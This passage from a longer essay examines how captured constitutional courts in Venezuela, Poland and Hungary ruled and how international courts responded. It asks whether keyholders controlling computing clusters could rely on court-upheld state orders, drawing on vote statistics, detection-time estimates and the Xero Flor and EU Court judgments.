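| Deputies have no immunity while the Assembly is in contempt | Withdrawn |
| The government may set up oil ventures without the Assembly | Kept |
| The Assembly may not change the terms of those ventures | Kept |
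| The president may rewrite the article on oil ventures | Withdrawn |
| The Chamber or its delegate exercises the Assembly's powers | Withdrawn |
| Everything the Assembly does in contempt is void | Kept |

The judges withdrew the orders that had caused the outcry but kept the answer the oil company had asked for. The Assembly regained none of its powers, because the finding of contempt remained. On 3 April the Permanent Council of the OAS called the rulings an alteration of the constitutional order, but inter-American bodies could not make Venezuela comply. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán count more than 90 violent deaths at demonstrations between 4 April and 20 June.

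The timing of the reversal also suggests that Maduro was in charge. An independent court may correct a bad judgment, but these judges changed theirs within a day of a meeting he had called. Public pressure and the attorney general's dissent helped bring about the reversal, but they did so by influencing Maduro.

On 1 May Maduro called an election for a Constituent Assembly, a body with power to rewrite the constitution. The opposition said voters first had to agree to this in a referendum, but the Constitutional Chamber ruled that no referendum was needed. The opposition boycotted the election in July. The new body dismissed Ortega Díaz the day after it first met, and on 18 August it gave itself the power to pass laws. The National Assembly had lost its legislative powers to a body that Maduro's supporters controlled, roughly what the withdrawn part of ruling 156 would have achieved. The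 Constituent Assembly never produced a new constitution.

### Deciding who is president

The Tribunal has since ruled twice on who holds the presidency. After the election of 28 July 2024, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner but published no results by polling station. The opposition published copies of tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, and these gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about two-thirds of the vote. Maduro asked the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber to review the election. On 22 August the chamber said it had examined the electoral material, and it confirmed his victory without releasing the detailed figures. It also found González in contempt for failing to attend its hearings.

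On 3 January 2026 United States forces captured Maduro and flew him out of the country. The same day, the Constitutional Chamber ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. She was already next in line, but it was less clear how long she could stay. If a president is permanently absent early in a term, the constitution requires an election within 30 days. If the absence is temporary, the vice-president can serve for 90 days, and the Assembly can extend this by another 90. The judges called Maduro's absence "forced" and put off deciding which rule applied. Rodríguez was still acting president in late October, according to Europa Press' *El Parlamento venezolano conforma el comité encargado de proponer a los nuevos* (2026).

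These two rulings matter for a court-approval rule because keyholders need to know whose orders count as state orders before they ask whether a court has upheld them, and in Venezuela the same judges decide both questions.

### Back to 32 seats

The Assembly has changed the size of the Tribunal twice more. A reform in 2022 cut it from 32 judges to 20. The campaign group Acceso a la Justicia complained at the time that the governing party had kept political control of appointments, according to ALnavío's *ong denuncia que el chavismo opto por retener el control politico*. In May 2026 another reform raised the number back to 32.

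The 12 new seats match the number that the government added in 2004, but this time the Tribunal's renewal is part of talks that the government and part of the opposition began in 2026 with American support. CiudadCCS's *AN juramenta a los 23 integrantes del Comité de Postulaciones del TSJ* lists the members of the committee that will screen candidates. Eleven are deputies and 12 come from outside the Assembly, including some nominated by independent associations.

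There are also reasons for doubt. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) notes that Rodríguez belonged to the political regime whose reforms helped weaken the rule of law. The Tribunal has also been filling gaps with substitute judges. In *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026), Runrun.es counts 12 of them, including eight in chambers the Assembly had not chosen them for. Since the Tribunal had 20 seats before the reform, substitutes appear to outnumber its regular judges.

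Montero reports in *Impugnaciones y exclusiones sacuden el proceso de selección de nuevos magistrados* that the committee had rejected about 200 applications by early December, and that activists were questioning more than 100 of the remaining candidates. Interviews had begun by 3 December, according to *Iniciaron entrevistas a aspirantes al TSJ* (Linares, 2026), but the Assembly had not yet appointed anyone. Until it does, it will be hard to tell whether the process is repairing the court or packing it a second time.

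### A compute order on 29 March 2017

Suppose five keyholders control Venezuela's largest computing cluster and follow the plain rule, with the Constitutional Chamber as the highest competent court. On 28 March 2017 a state technology company asks the Chamber whether the intelligence service may use the cluster to search phone records and social media for people who supported the Assembly's resolution on the Democratic Charter. An order to do this would be plainly illegitimate. On 29 March the judges reply that nothing prevents the search, and they tell the keyholders to unlock the cluster and report to the Chamber.

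The rule assumes that one state body issues an order and judges then review it, which protects keyholders only if different people control the two steps. Here the order comes from the judges themselves, so a careful keyholder could fairly object that nobody has upheld it. That objection would gain the keyholders very little time, because Maduro could issue the same order in his own name on 30 March and the judges could uphold it the next day. They took no longer than that in the oil company case.

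Requiring a final judgment would not help either. The plain rule excludes provisional rulings, but on 29 March the judges described ruling 156 as binding on everyone, and they did not say until 1 April that parts of it had been provisional. If keyholders had unlocked the cluster on 29 March, the intelligence service would have had its list of names by the time they learned that the judgment might never have been final.

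The judges might not have withdrawn the order. On 1 April they gave up their general claim to the Assembly's powers but kept the specific permission for oil ventures, and a permission to use one cluster for one purpose looks more like the oil permission. Ortega Díaz's statement on 31 March would have given the keyholders a serious legal reason to doubt the ruling, but under the plain rule her opinion does not count against the court's.

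If the university had refused, the judges could have treated it as they treated the Assembly, by holding it in contempt, declaring its refusals void and transferring its role to a body of their choosing. The lock might still have delayed the police, but only because a keyholder had broken the plain rule.

Under the rule, the judgments that would have given the intelligence service access to the cluster would also have denied access to the elected Assembly. The Assembly's resolution of 21 March had called for a humanitarian channel to bring in food and medicine. If the Assembly had passed a law that month to use the cluster for planning those deliveries, keyholders would have had to refuse, because the judges had declared its laws void in advance.

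In July 2017 the Assembly, which held that the December 2015 appointments were invalid, swore in 33 judges of its own. A keyholder abroad might have recognised them as the lawful court. English judges later faced a similar question when they had to decide which Venezuelan authorities to recognise in a dispute over the country's gold at the Bank of England. Intelligence agents arrested one of the new judges, Ángel Zerpa, the day after the ceremony, and most of the others fled. A keyholder in Caracas who followed their rulings would also have risked arrest.

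## Statistical studies of how captured courts vote

To measure how often a captured court sides with its government, researchers mark each judge's vote as for or against the government and compare the votes before and after the takeover. Famous rulings, such as Ruling 156 in Venezuela and the Polish abortion judgment, don't show that frequency.

### Sixteen percentage points in Poland

*Judicial transformation* (Dalla Pellegrina, Kantorowicz and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,389 votes that 48 judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal cast between January 2003 and October 2023. The votes come from 443 judgments in abstract review, where a public body such as the president, the ombudsman or a group of deputies asks the Tribunal to check a law outside any individual dispute. A vote counts as pro-government if it matches the position of the party in power at the time. The judges vote in secret,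 so a judge who published no dissent counts as agreeing with the judgment.

The study measures how much more often judges chosen by Law and Justice voted for the government after the party won the October 2015 election, then subtracts the same change among judges chosen by other parties. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the judges alike, such as better-drafted laws. The difference was about 16 percentage points.

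Almost all of the rise came from new judges. When the researchers separated Law and Justice's appointees by date, those who joined after the election accounted for a rise of about 15 points, and they could not distinguish the change among the older appointees from zero. Judges chosen by Civic Platform didn't move towards the new government either. In 2017, Varol, Dalla Pellegrina and Garoupa had reached a similar result for Turkey, where the Constitutional Court became more deferential after 2010 mainly because its members changed.

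The finding about new judges is solid, but the finding about sitting judges is weaker than it looks. Law and Justice had last been in power from 2005 to 2007, so its older appointees' nine-year terms would have ended by about the end of 2016, leaving only about a year to see whether their voting changed. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues acknowledge that only 15 judges of any party served both before and after the election.

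The yearly estimates are also unstable. In one version, the effect among new appointees falls from 27 points in the first year to 14 in the second and 9 in the third. In another, it starts at 15 points and rises to 28 before falling. The overall rise appears in every version, but a keyholder shouldn't put much weight on the estimate for any single year.

### Individual judges in Hungary

Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, counted how often each judge sided with the government in the 37 non-unanimous rulings between 2010 and 2014 in which the full court reviewed the new government's laws. Excluding Mihály Bihari, a former Socialist deputy, the judges whom Fidesz alone had elected did so 81 percent of the time. The four judges nominated by left-wing parties opposed the government 85 percent of the time.

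| Judge | Who chose the judge | Sided with the government |
|---|---|---|
| István Balsai | Fidesz alone | 97% |
| Péter Szalay | Fidesz alone | 73% |
| István Stumpf | Fidesz alone | 45% |
| Barnabás Lenkovics | The right, with the left's consent | 78% |
| Péter Kovács | The right, with the left's consent | 36% |
| Péter Paczolay | Both sides jointly | 43% |
| András Bragyova | The left, with the right's consent | 3% |

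Stumpf voted against the government more often than for it, even though his career suggested he would be loyal. He had been a minister in Orbán's first government and was advising the prime minister shortly before he joined the court. Szente notes that he moved closer to the government over time. Lenkovics sided with Fidesz more reliably than Szalay did, although Lenkovics had needed the left's consent and Szalay had not.

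*Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015), which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote with two other organisations, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Eötvös Károly Institute, looks at how the court as a whole ruled in 23 important cases from September 2011 to September 2014. The government won none of the ten cases decided before judges chosen by Fidesz alone became the majority in April 2013, and ten of the 13 decided after that.

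The contrast is striking, but the three organisations chose the rulings themselves, and all three were critical of the government. The law had also changed. One of the ten victories was the court's refusal to review the content of the Fourth Amendment, but that amendment had just forbidden such reviews, so an independent court might have refused too.

### Counting in Venezuela

The closest Venezuelan equivalent covers far more decisions, but none from before the government added 12 seats to the Supreme Tribunal. Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015) summarises a count of the tribunal's decisions from 2005 to 2013. The Constitutional Chamber issued 20,798 decisions in that period, and about 9 percent dealt with direct challenges to public authorities. The challengers won, at least in part, in 7 percent of these,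 or roughly 130 cases. The judges turned away 47 percent as inadmissible, ended 30 percent without deciding the merits and rejected 16 percent.

A low success rate proves little by itself, since independent courts also reject many weak challenges. Which challenges succeeded matters more. Most of the annulled rules came from states and municipalities, and only two successful challenges concerned presidential decrees. The chamber never annulled a national law in an area the government had declared strategic.

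Another chamber, which hears disputes over administrative acts, provides a more direct comparison. It granted 99 of 100 requests by public bodies for urgent temporary orders against private parties, but only 17 of 966 requests by private parties for such orders against public bodies. Officials may have sued only when they had a strong case, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it.

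The same research covered 45,474 decisions across three chambers. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) summarizes it as finding that the Tribunal had never ruled against the government, which overstates the result. The administrative chamber rejected 1,079 of 1,197 suits to annul official acts, so about one in ten succeeded at least in part. A keyholder who assumed that a captured court never rules against the state would have mistaken this one for an independent court.

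The best evidence of the Venezuelan court's loyalty to the government came when the opposition won control of the National Assembly. Cepaz (2018), a human rights organisation in Venezuela, counts 51 rulings against the new Assembly in 15 months. A court that simply respected legislatures would have kept doing so after the election.

### Fewer cases and lower trust in Poland

A takeover also changes who goes to the court. Figures in the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Narzędzie w rękach władzy* (2022) show that Polish courts referred an average of 56 legal questions a year to the Constitutional Tribunal from 2010 to 2014, and 135 in 2015. They referred 21 in 2016 and no more than 23 in any of the next four years. Applications to review statutes fell later, from 54 in 2016 to 18 in 2017, after Przyłębska became the Tribunal's president. Complaints from individuals rose from 32 in 2018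 to 142 in 2020.

The foundation suggests that people who could bring cases lost trust in the Tribunal, or that the governing party had taken over the bodies that used to bring cases. The National Council of the Judiciary, for example, applied only once, in the case about its own membership. The judges' referrals fell while the Tribunal still had an independent majority, so lawyers may notice trouble early. But the government was refusing to publish judgments that year, which would have discouraged referrals to any court.

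Public trust fell as well. In polls by the Polish institute CBOS, cited by Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, around 40 percent of Poles rated the Tribunal's work as good and 10 percent as bad until late 2015. In December 2020, 20 percent rated it as good and 59 percent as bad. That poll came two months after the abortion ruling, so it probably measured anger at the ruling as well as doubts about the Tribunal's independence.

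*From Parallel Constitutions to Schrödinger's Tribunals* (Joński, 2026) finds that approval of the captured Tribunal came largely from people who called themselves right-wing and regularly attended religious services. The same group had been most opposed to the 1997 constitution and most supportive of packing the court. Keyholders are likely to disagree along similar lines. If a company's directors and a university's governors vote for different parties, they may see the same court differently even if they all study its record carefully.

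### Loyalty, sound law and missing cases

A judge who votes for the government may be right about the law. Szente considers whether Hungarian judges were following a legal philosophy that happened to suit their party. He rejects this explanation because he found no consistent method of interpretation in their opinions, while their alliances stayed the same whatever the subject. His argument is persuasive for Balsai but less so for Bragyova, who opposed 97 percent of the government's contested laws. Bragyova may have been partisan, or the laws may have been bad, and European institutions also criticized many of them. Szente replies that those institutions weren't applying the Hungarian constitution, which is true but doesn't show that Bragyova misapplied it.

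Seeing how the same judges vote under a different government would help to separate loyalty from legal conviction. The Polish data end on the day of the October 2023 election, just before that test became possible. The Hungarian court's rulings against Fidesz in August 2026 are a weak test because Article 24(5) left the judges little choice.

The laws under review also change. Research that Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues review found that populist governments in Austria produced more unconstitutional policies. If a government starts passing worse laws and its court keeps upholding the same share of them, the count shows no change even though the court has become more lenient. A change in the laws can also be mistaken for a change in the court. Many Portuguese commentators thought their Constitutional Court had transformed itself during the austerity of the early 2010s, but the statistics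 pointed to unusual legislation rather than a change in how the judges behaved. A shift in Spain in 2012 had a similar explanation.

Simple counts can also miss the ways a loyal court helps its government. Szente (2023), in *Court-Packing Accomplished*, gives several examples from Hungary:

- The judges postponed a challenge to a law aimed at the Central European University until the university had moved to Vienna, so for years there was no ruling to count.
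- They struck down minor provisions of a law and kept its substance, which looks like a defeat for the government.
- They let the justice minister authorise secret surveillance without a judge, provided that he gave reasons.

Keyholders might receive a ruling much like the one on surveillance, upholding an order to search private messages on a condition that places no burden on the government.

Some rulings never appear in the official journal. TVP Info quotes Święczkowski demanding that Tusk's government publish 67 Tribunal rulings from 2024 to 2026. A keyholder who counted only published judgments would have missed all 67.

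These studies also help check the invented figure of 98 percent for a captured court's approval rate. The Hungarian government won 77 percent of the important rulings after April 2013, so 98 percent looks too high as an average. But the Venezuelan government's defeats were mostly on matters it cared little about, and Szente (2023) argues that the Hungarian court came to protect the government in all politically important cases. An order to release a large cluster would probably be important to the government, so the average understates the risk that a captured court would uphold it.

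### How long a keyholder would need to notice

Suppose a keyholder wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time and catches a real change 80 percent of the time. If the court's usual rate of siding with the government is *p* and its new rate is *q*, the number of rulings needed after the change is roughly

*n* = [1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*q* − *p*)².

If Poland's usual rate is assumed to be 60 percent, the keyholder needs about 53 judgments to detect the 16-point rise. If the usual rate is itself estimated from past judgments, the keyholder needs about 100 from before the change and 100 from after it. The Polish data contain 443 judgments, or about 21 a year, so the wait would be between two and a half and five years. It could easily be longer, because the Tribunal registered 22 applications for review of statutes in 2019 and only three had led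 to a judgment by the end of 2020. Counting individual votes wouldn't shorten the wait much, because judges who hear the same case respond to the same arguments, so their votes aren't independent evidence.

The Hungarian change was larger. If ten defeats and two victories came in random order, both victories would come last only one time in 66, so a keyholder might have become suspicious after two rulings. But one of those two was the refusal to review the Fourth Amendment, and the keyholder would have had to choose the right cases before knowing their outcomes. Under the more cautious assumption of a rise from 50 to 77 percent, detecting the change would take about 19 rulings, or about two years at the pace of the 13 rulings after April 2013.

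In Venezuela, the difference in temporary orders was so large that four requests from each side would probably have revealed it. Public bodies made about 11 such requests a year, so a keyholder would have needed four or five months to detect the difference. Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela’s Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024) dates the takeover from a law in May 2004 to the appointments that December.

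| Court and sign of capture | Length of the takeover | Further wait for enough rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Poland: 16-point rise in rulings for the government | 13 months | 2½ to 5 years |
| Hungary: 27-point rise in important rulings for the government | 33 months | About 2 years |
| Venezuela: temporary orders for the state but not against it | 7 months | 4 to 5 months |

The Polish takeover runs from the change of government to Przyłębska's appointment, and the Hungarian one from the new nomination rule to the new majority. Three cases can't show how common capture is or how long it usually takes, especially since researchers tend to study courts that already look suspicious. The V-Dem project asks experts to rate political institutions around the world every year, with separate ratings for court packing and purges of judges. Researchers can use those ratings to estimate how often governments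 attack courts, but not how often the judges then become obedient.

Dissents could give a keyholder an earlier warning. In Hungary, Balsai, Egon Dienes-Oehm, Béla Pokol and Mária Szívós joined the court in September 2011, 19 months before the majority changed. Each dissented in the government's favour in at least two-thirds of the important rulings it lost. By the end of 2012, a keyholder could have predicted from these dissents how the court would rule once judges like these held a majority.

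Polish law required the Tribunal to assign judges to cases alphabetically, so uneven assignments can also be evidence of capture. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights examined the panels that decided whether to exclude a judge from a case between February 2017 and June 2018. Six judges filled 55 of the 66 places. An even rotation among 15 judges would have given any six of them about 26. Piotr Pszczółkowski, whom Law and Justice had elected but who proved independent, got none. The pattern is far too strong to be chance, but the figures came from a letter that seven judges wrote in June 2018, a year and a half after Przyłębska took over.

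Early signs also raise more false alarms. Before 2015, Civic Platform's judges tended to support its government, and *Political positions and networks of judges* finds that Hungary's court already had political blocs before 2010. A keyholder who treated every partisan pattern as capture would have distrusted both courts while they were still striking down government laws. But waiting for better evidence would have taken too long if the government sent its compute order to the court as soon as it had a majority there.

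## International court rulings against captured national courts

Counting votes can take a keyholder years, but a court outside the country may already have examined the same judges. Three such courts have ruled on Poland, Hungary or Venezuela. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, decides whether a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has the final say on EU law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in Costa Rica, applies a similar human rights treaty in Latin America. These courts can declare that a state has broken a treaty and tell it what it must do, but they rely on the state to comply.

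### The three-step test in Xero Flor

Xero Flor, a Polish company that grows turf, went to court in 2012 over damage that wild animals had done to its land. A government regulation limited its compensation, and the company argued that the limit was unconstitutional. In July 2017 a panel of the Constitutional Tribunal closed the case without striking down the limit. Mariusz Muszyński, one of the three understudies, sat on the panel.

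In *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Muszyński's presence had denied the company the "tribunal established by law" that the Convention guarantees. It used a test from an earlier case about Iceland, where a justice minister had broken the rules for selecting appeal judges.

The first step is to look for a manifest breach of the country's own law on appointing judges, meaning one that is objectively identifiable. The Strasbourg court found three such breaches. The new Sejm declared the October 2015 elections of judges void without the power to do so, it then elected judges to seats that were already filled, and President Duda refused to swear in the judges entitled to those seats.

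The Strasbourg judges based these findings on the Tribunal's own rulings from 2015 and 2016. The Polish government cited an October 2017 ruling in which the Tribunal had accepted the understudies. The Strasbourg judges gave that ruling "little, if any, weight" because the panel had disregarded the earlier rulings without a substantive reason, and two of its five judges were understudies whose own seats were at stake.

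At the second step, the court considers how serious the breach was. A breach counts if it disregards a fundamental rule or otherwise defeats the purpose of the guarantee, which is to protect judges from outside influence, but not if it is purely technical and has no bearing on whether the appointment was legitimate. The Sejm had broken a fundamental rule about which parliament fills which seat. The Strasbourg court also counted against Poland that Duda had sworn in the new judges just before the Tribunal was due to rule, and that the government had refused to publish the judgments that went against it.

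The third step is to check whether national courts reviewed the breach properly and offered a remedy. The Polish government conceded that the company had no way to challenge Muszyński's election.

Xero Flor received €3,418 for legal costs. It had also claimed about €18,500 in lost compensation, but the judges refused to speculate about what a lawful panel would have decided.

Krzysztof Wojtyczek, the Polish judge on the Strasbourg bench, agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning. He thought the basic problem was that no Polish law lets the Sejm cancel a judge's election. He also said his colleagues had overlooked the fact that Polish courts had already examined the disputed elections, and had misunderstood parts of the Polish system. If he was right, a seven-judge court with written arguments from both sides still made mistakes about Polish law, and a keyholder such as a data-centre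 company, with a week to answer an order, would probably make more.

### Applying the test without waiting for Strasbourg

A keyholder could still have applied much of this reasoning before 2021. By the end of 2016, the Tribunal's rulings, the dates of the oaths and the names of the understudies were public. A keyholder who received the surveillance order imagined for 2018 could have checked whether an understudy sat on the panel and discounted the 2017 ruling because two of the judges who issued it were judging their own case.

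The test would have missed most of the capture, though. The violation in Xero Flor came from one judge's participation in one case. By 2018 Law and Justice had elected most of the Tribunal's judges, many of them to properly vacant seats. A panel made up only of judges elected to such seats would have passed the test, however reliably they voted for the government.

Hungary would be an even harder case, because Fidesz changed the appointment rules before using them, so there would be no breach to find at the first step. The Strasbourg court left room for such cases when it said that a procedure that seems to follow domestic law may still produce results that defeat the purpose of the guarantee. But it also accepts that parliaments may choose judges. Without a clear breach, each keyholder would have to decide how much political influence is too much, and they could easily disagree.

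### The Polish Tribunal's replies in 2021

On the day of the Xero Flor judgment, Julia Przyłębska, then the Tribunal's president, said that the European Court of Human Rights had no legal basis to rule, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's constitutional court not a tribunal established by law, rules ECHR* (2021). In June 2021 the Tribunal declared that the judgment did not exist in Polish law as far as it concerned the Tribunal.

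On 14 July 2021 the Tribunal held that Poland need not obey the EU Court's interim orders about the organisation of Polish courts. Wolne Sądy's *Constitutional Tribunal on CJEU interim measures* notes that Stanisław Piotrowicz, a former Law and Justice deputy, chaired the five-judge panel, which included Justyn Piskorski, who had taken over an understudy's seat. On 7 October, at Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's request, the Tribunal barred Polish courts from using EU law to examine whether judges had been properly appointed.

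On 24 November the Tribunal answered the Strasbourg court more fully, this time at the request of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. It held that it was not a "court" under the Convention's fair-trial guarantee, and that the Strasbourg court could not review the election of the Tribunal's judges.

These rulings matter for the plain rule that keyholders obey only court-upheld orders, because they came from the court that keyholders would have been following. If a university keyholder had refused an order and cited Xero Flor, the government could have produced a judgment from Poland's constitutional court holding that Xero Flor had no effect.

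### The EU Court's ruling on the whole Tribunal

In December 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU law, began proceedings over the July and October rulings. It also complained about how the three understudies and Przyłębska had been appointed. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* notes that Tusk's government later withdrew Poland's defence and accepted all the complaints, but the EU judges still had to decide for themselves whether Poland had broken the law.

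On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the whole case against Poland in C-448/23. *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) gives two main holdings, the first being that rulings by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal breached EU law. The Court held that a national court that suspects the EU has exceeded its powers must refer the question to the EU Court and can't decide it alone. It also held that Poland can't use its constitutional identity to escape the values it accepted when it joined the EU.

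The second holding is that the Tribunal is not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. This goes further than Xero Flor because it applies to the whole institution, including panels without any judge elected to an already filled seat. One reason was Przyłębska's appointment as the Tribunal's president in December 2016, when the judges' assembly put forward candidates without the majority support that the constitution required. Because the president chose the panels, a flaw in her appointment could affect every case.

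By the time of the judgment, however, Święczkowski had replaced Przyłębska, and the EU Court based its conclusion on her appointment, not his. Two successors to the understudies were still on the bench. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski argues in *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the irregularities had "contaminated" the entire Tribunal, but he makes clear that the word is his own.

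### The interim order of May 2026

The European Court of Human Rights acted much faster in *Dziurda and Others v. Poland*. The applicants, Dziurda, Korwin-Piotrowska, Markiewicz and Taborowski, are four of the five judges whom President Nawrocki would not swear in. On 6 May, less than eight weeks after the Sejm elected them, the court ordered Polish authorities to "refrain from hindering" them in taking up their duties.

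Tusk overstated the effect of the interim measure when he announced that Strasbourg had "unequivocally resolved" the matter. An interim measure preserves a person's position while the case continues and does not settle who is right. Trela (2026) reports in *Święczkowski pod lupą ETPCz?* that the Strasbourg court formally notified the Polish government of the case only in August.

The Tribunal rejected the order the same day. Its spokeswoman, Weronika Ścibor, said that Strasbourg had no authority over Poland's constitutional structure and that the four had not tried the Polish courts first. The second objection is generally fair, since Strasbourg is meant to be a last resort. But Nawrocki's chief of staff maintained that only the Tribunal could settle the dispute, according to Notes from Poland's *European court orders Polish constitutional tribunal to accept judges rejected by president*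 (2026), so the four would have had to seek help from the institution that was keeping them out. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026) reports that six days after the order, the Tribunal in effect endorsed Nawrocki's right to refuse the oaths.

The order strengthened the four judges' legal case, but Święczkowski kept them out until the takeover of 30 October. The International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation, thought the way they took over breached international standards on judicial independence. It also criticised Nawrocki for refusing the oaths, according to Notes from Poland's *International Commission of Jurists criticises takeover of Polish constitutional court* (2026).

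Poland's Supreme Court then sided against Strasbourg. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports its resolution of 18 November, which holds that a Tribunal ruling is valid only if every judge on the panel took the oath in the president's presence. It also holds that rulings take effect even if the government refuses to publish them. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, replied that the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it. A keyholder would now have a Strasbourg interim order in favour of four judges and a Supreme Court resolution against them, and the Supreme Court's authority is also in dispute. The interim order doesn't cover Maciej Berek, because the Sejm elected him later.

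### Hungary's judges and András Baka

On 6 November 2012, the EU Court ruled against Hungary's forced retirement of judges, which the Commission had challenged as age discrimination in employment. The court accepted uniform pension rules and a better mix of ages as legitimate aims, but found the change far too abrupt. Judges' retirement age had fallen by eight years almost at once, while the general pension age was due to rise by three years over eight years.

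The ruling helped bring about the softer law of 2013, but a keyholder would have learned little from the ruling about political control of the courts, because the Commission had not raised that issue in its case.

*Baka v. Hungary* dealt with politics more directly. András Baka had criticised the government's judicial reforms as president of the Supreme Court, and constitutional provisions ended his term on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. On 23 June 2016 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his rights by leaving him no court that could review his dismissal, and by punishing him for his criticism in a way that could discourage other judges from speaking. It awarded him €70,000 in damages, plus costs, but he did not get the post back.

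The first finding is relevant to a compute order that Parliament writes into Hungary's constitution, where the Constitutional Court can't review its content. In Baka's case, the Strasbourg court objected partly because Parliament had acted at the constitutional level, which put his dismissal beyond the reach of Hungarian courts. A person whose rights the compute order affected might therefore have a case in Strasbourg after losing in Budapest, though probably not until years after the keyholders had unlocked the cluster.

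### Venezuela's exit from the American Convention

In August 2008 the Inter-American Court held, in *Apitz Barbera*, that Venezuela had violated the rights of three administrative judges it dismissed in 2003, and ordered it to reinstate them. That December Venezuela's Constitutional Chamber declared the judgment unenforceable and asked the government to withdraw from the American Convention on Human Rights.

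Chávez's government gave notice in September 2012 that Venezuela would withdraw from the American Convention on Human Rights, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The Convention still covers what Venezuela did before then, but the rushed judicial appointments of December 2015 and the rulings that took over the National Assembly's powers came afterwards, so the Inter-American Court of Human Rights could not hold Venezuela to the Convention over them. The Inter-American Commission, a separate body that monitors human rights in the Americas, could still publish criticism but could not obtain a binding judgment.

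Venezuela's opposition-led Assembly voted in 2019 to rejoin the American Convention on Human Rights, but Maduro's government didn't recognise the decision. An outside court can rule on a treaty only if it knows who represents the state, and in Venezuela this was disputed.

### How long the rulings took

| National action | Outside ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Poland elects three understudies, December 2015 | Strasbourg, May 2021 | 5 years 5 months |
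| Poland elects three understudies, December 2015 | EU Court, December 2025 | 10 years |
| Duda appoints Przyłębska, December 2016 | EU Court, December 2025 | 9 years |
| The Sejm's new judges shut out, spring 2026 | Strasbourg interim order, May 2026 | Under 8 weeks from their election |
| Hungary retires judges early, January 2012 | EU Court, November 2012 | 10 months |
| Hungary removes Baka, January 2012 | Strasbourg, June 2016 | 4 years 6 months |
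| Venezuela dismisses three judges, October 2003 | Inter-American Court, August 2008 | 4 years 9 months |
| Venezuela's judges take the Assembly's powers, March 2017 | None | No ruling under the Convention |

It took just over two years for a company with a suitable case to lose in Poland and apply to Strasbourg, and the court there took another three years and four months to decide Xero Flor. Diritti Comparati blames the delay in Luxembourg on the Commission, which waited until the Tribunal attacked the primacy of EU law before it challenged the appointments. Neither court would have helped a keyholder much sooner than the voting statistics. Xero Flor came almost four and a half years after Przyłębska's appointment, and a count of rulings would have needed two and a half to five years.

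The rulings changed so little partly because of delay, but also because Law and Justice didn't act on Xero Flor. It left in place the successors to the judges elected to seats that were already filled. The Tribunal itself then struck down the bill meant to repair it after the change of government.

Financial pressure worked somewhat better. In October 2021 the EU Court fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying an interim order about the disciplinary system for ordinary judges. Poland abolished the disputed disciplinary chamber the next year. It challenged the Commission's decision to deduct the unpaid fines from its EU funds, but lost in the EU General Court's *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025). Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports that the EU also froze other funds because Poland had missed rule-of-law targets. Such pressure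 depends on a government wanting to stay in the EU and needing the money, and it never extended to the Tribunal's membership.

### Whether outside courts have a mandate

A former Law and Justice prime minister called the 2025 judgment a "usurpation" of power, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). A critic in Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) objects that the EU Court lets nobody else decide whether it has overstepped its authority. The EU has only the powers its members gave it, so a court that alone defines those powers could enlarge them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which is independent, raised a similar concern in 2020 when it held that an EU Court judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases had exceeded the EU's powers.

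The objection to the Strasbourg court's ruling is more technical. The Convention protects people whose civil rights are being decided, whereas Poland's Tribunal compares laws with the constitution and never rules on an individual's rights. The court answered that a win before the Tribunal would have let Xero Flor reopen its compensation case. That answer is convincing for a company seeking compensation, but it would be less convincing if a group of deputies asked the Tribunal to review a statute on compute that no one had yet used.

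Dean Spielmann, the adviser to the EU Court in the 2025 case, replied that a country that freely joins the EU must respect the "rules of the game". His argument explains why EU law binds Poland, but it doesn't prove that the EU Court always interprets its own powers correctly.

The Strasbourg court's finding in Xero Flor against the judges elected to seats that were already filled depended very little on a foreign idea of how to choose judges. The court applied Poland's constitution as the Constitutional Tribunal had interpreted it before Law and Justice took control of the Tribunal. Anyone who accepts the Tribunal's judgment of December 2015 therefore has little reason to call Xero Flor an intrusion. Law and Justice also rejects that earlier judgment, so its dispute began with the Tribunal itself.

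Neither court's judgment expressly permits a government to ignore the Tribunal. Xero Flor concerned one panel, and Diritti Comparati calls it regrettable that the EU Court left the status of the Tribunal's rulings open. In other cases, the EU Court has told national judges to treat some decisions of improperly appointed judges as void. Tusk's supporters can reasonably extend that instruction to the Tribunal, but it fits a judge deciding a case better than a minister deciding which judgments to publish.

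The plain rule that keyholders obey only court-upheld orders assumes that the body upholding an order is a proper court. The international rulings against Poland's Constitutional Tribunal are good evidence against that assumption, but they don't protect a keyholder from the Polish police, who would be enforcing the Tribunal's judgment.

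## Custodians who received court-backed demands

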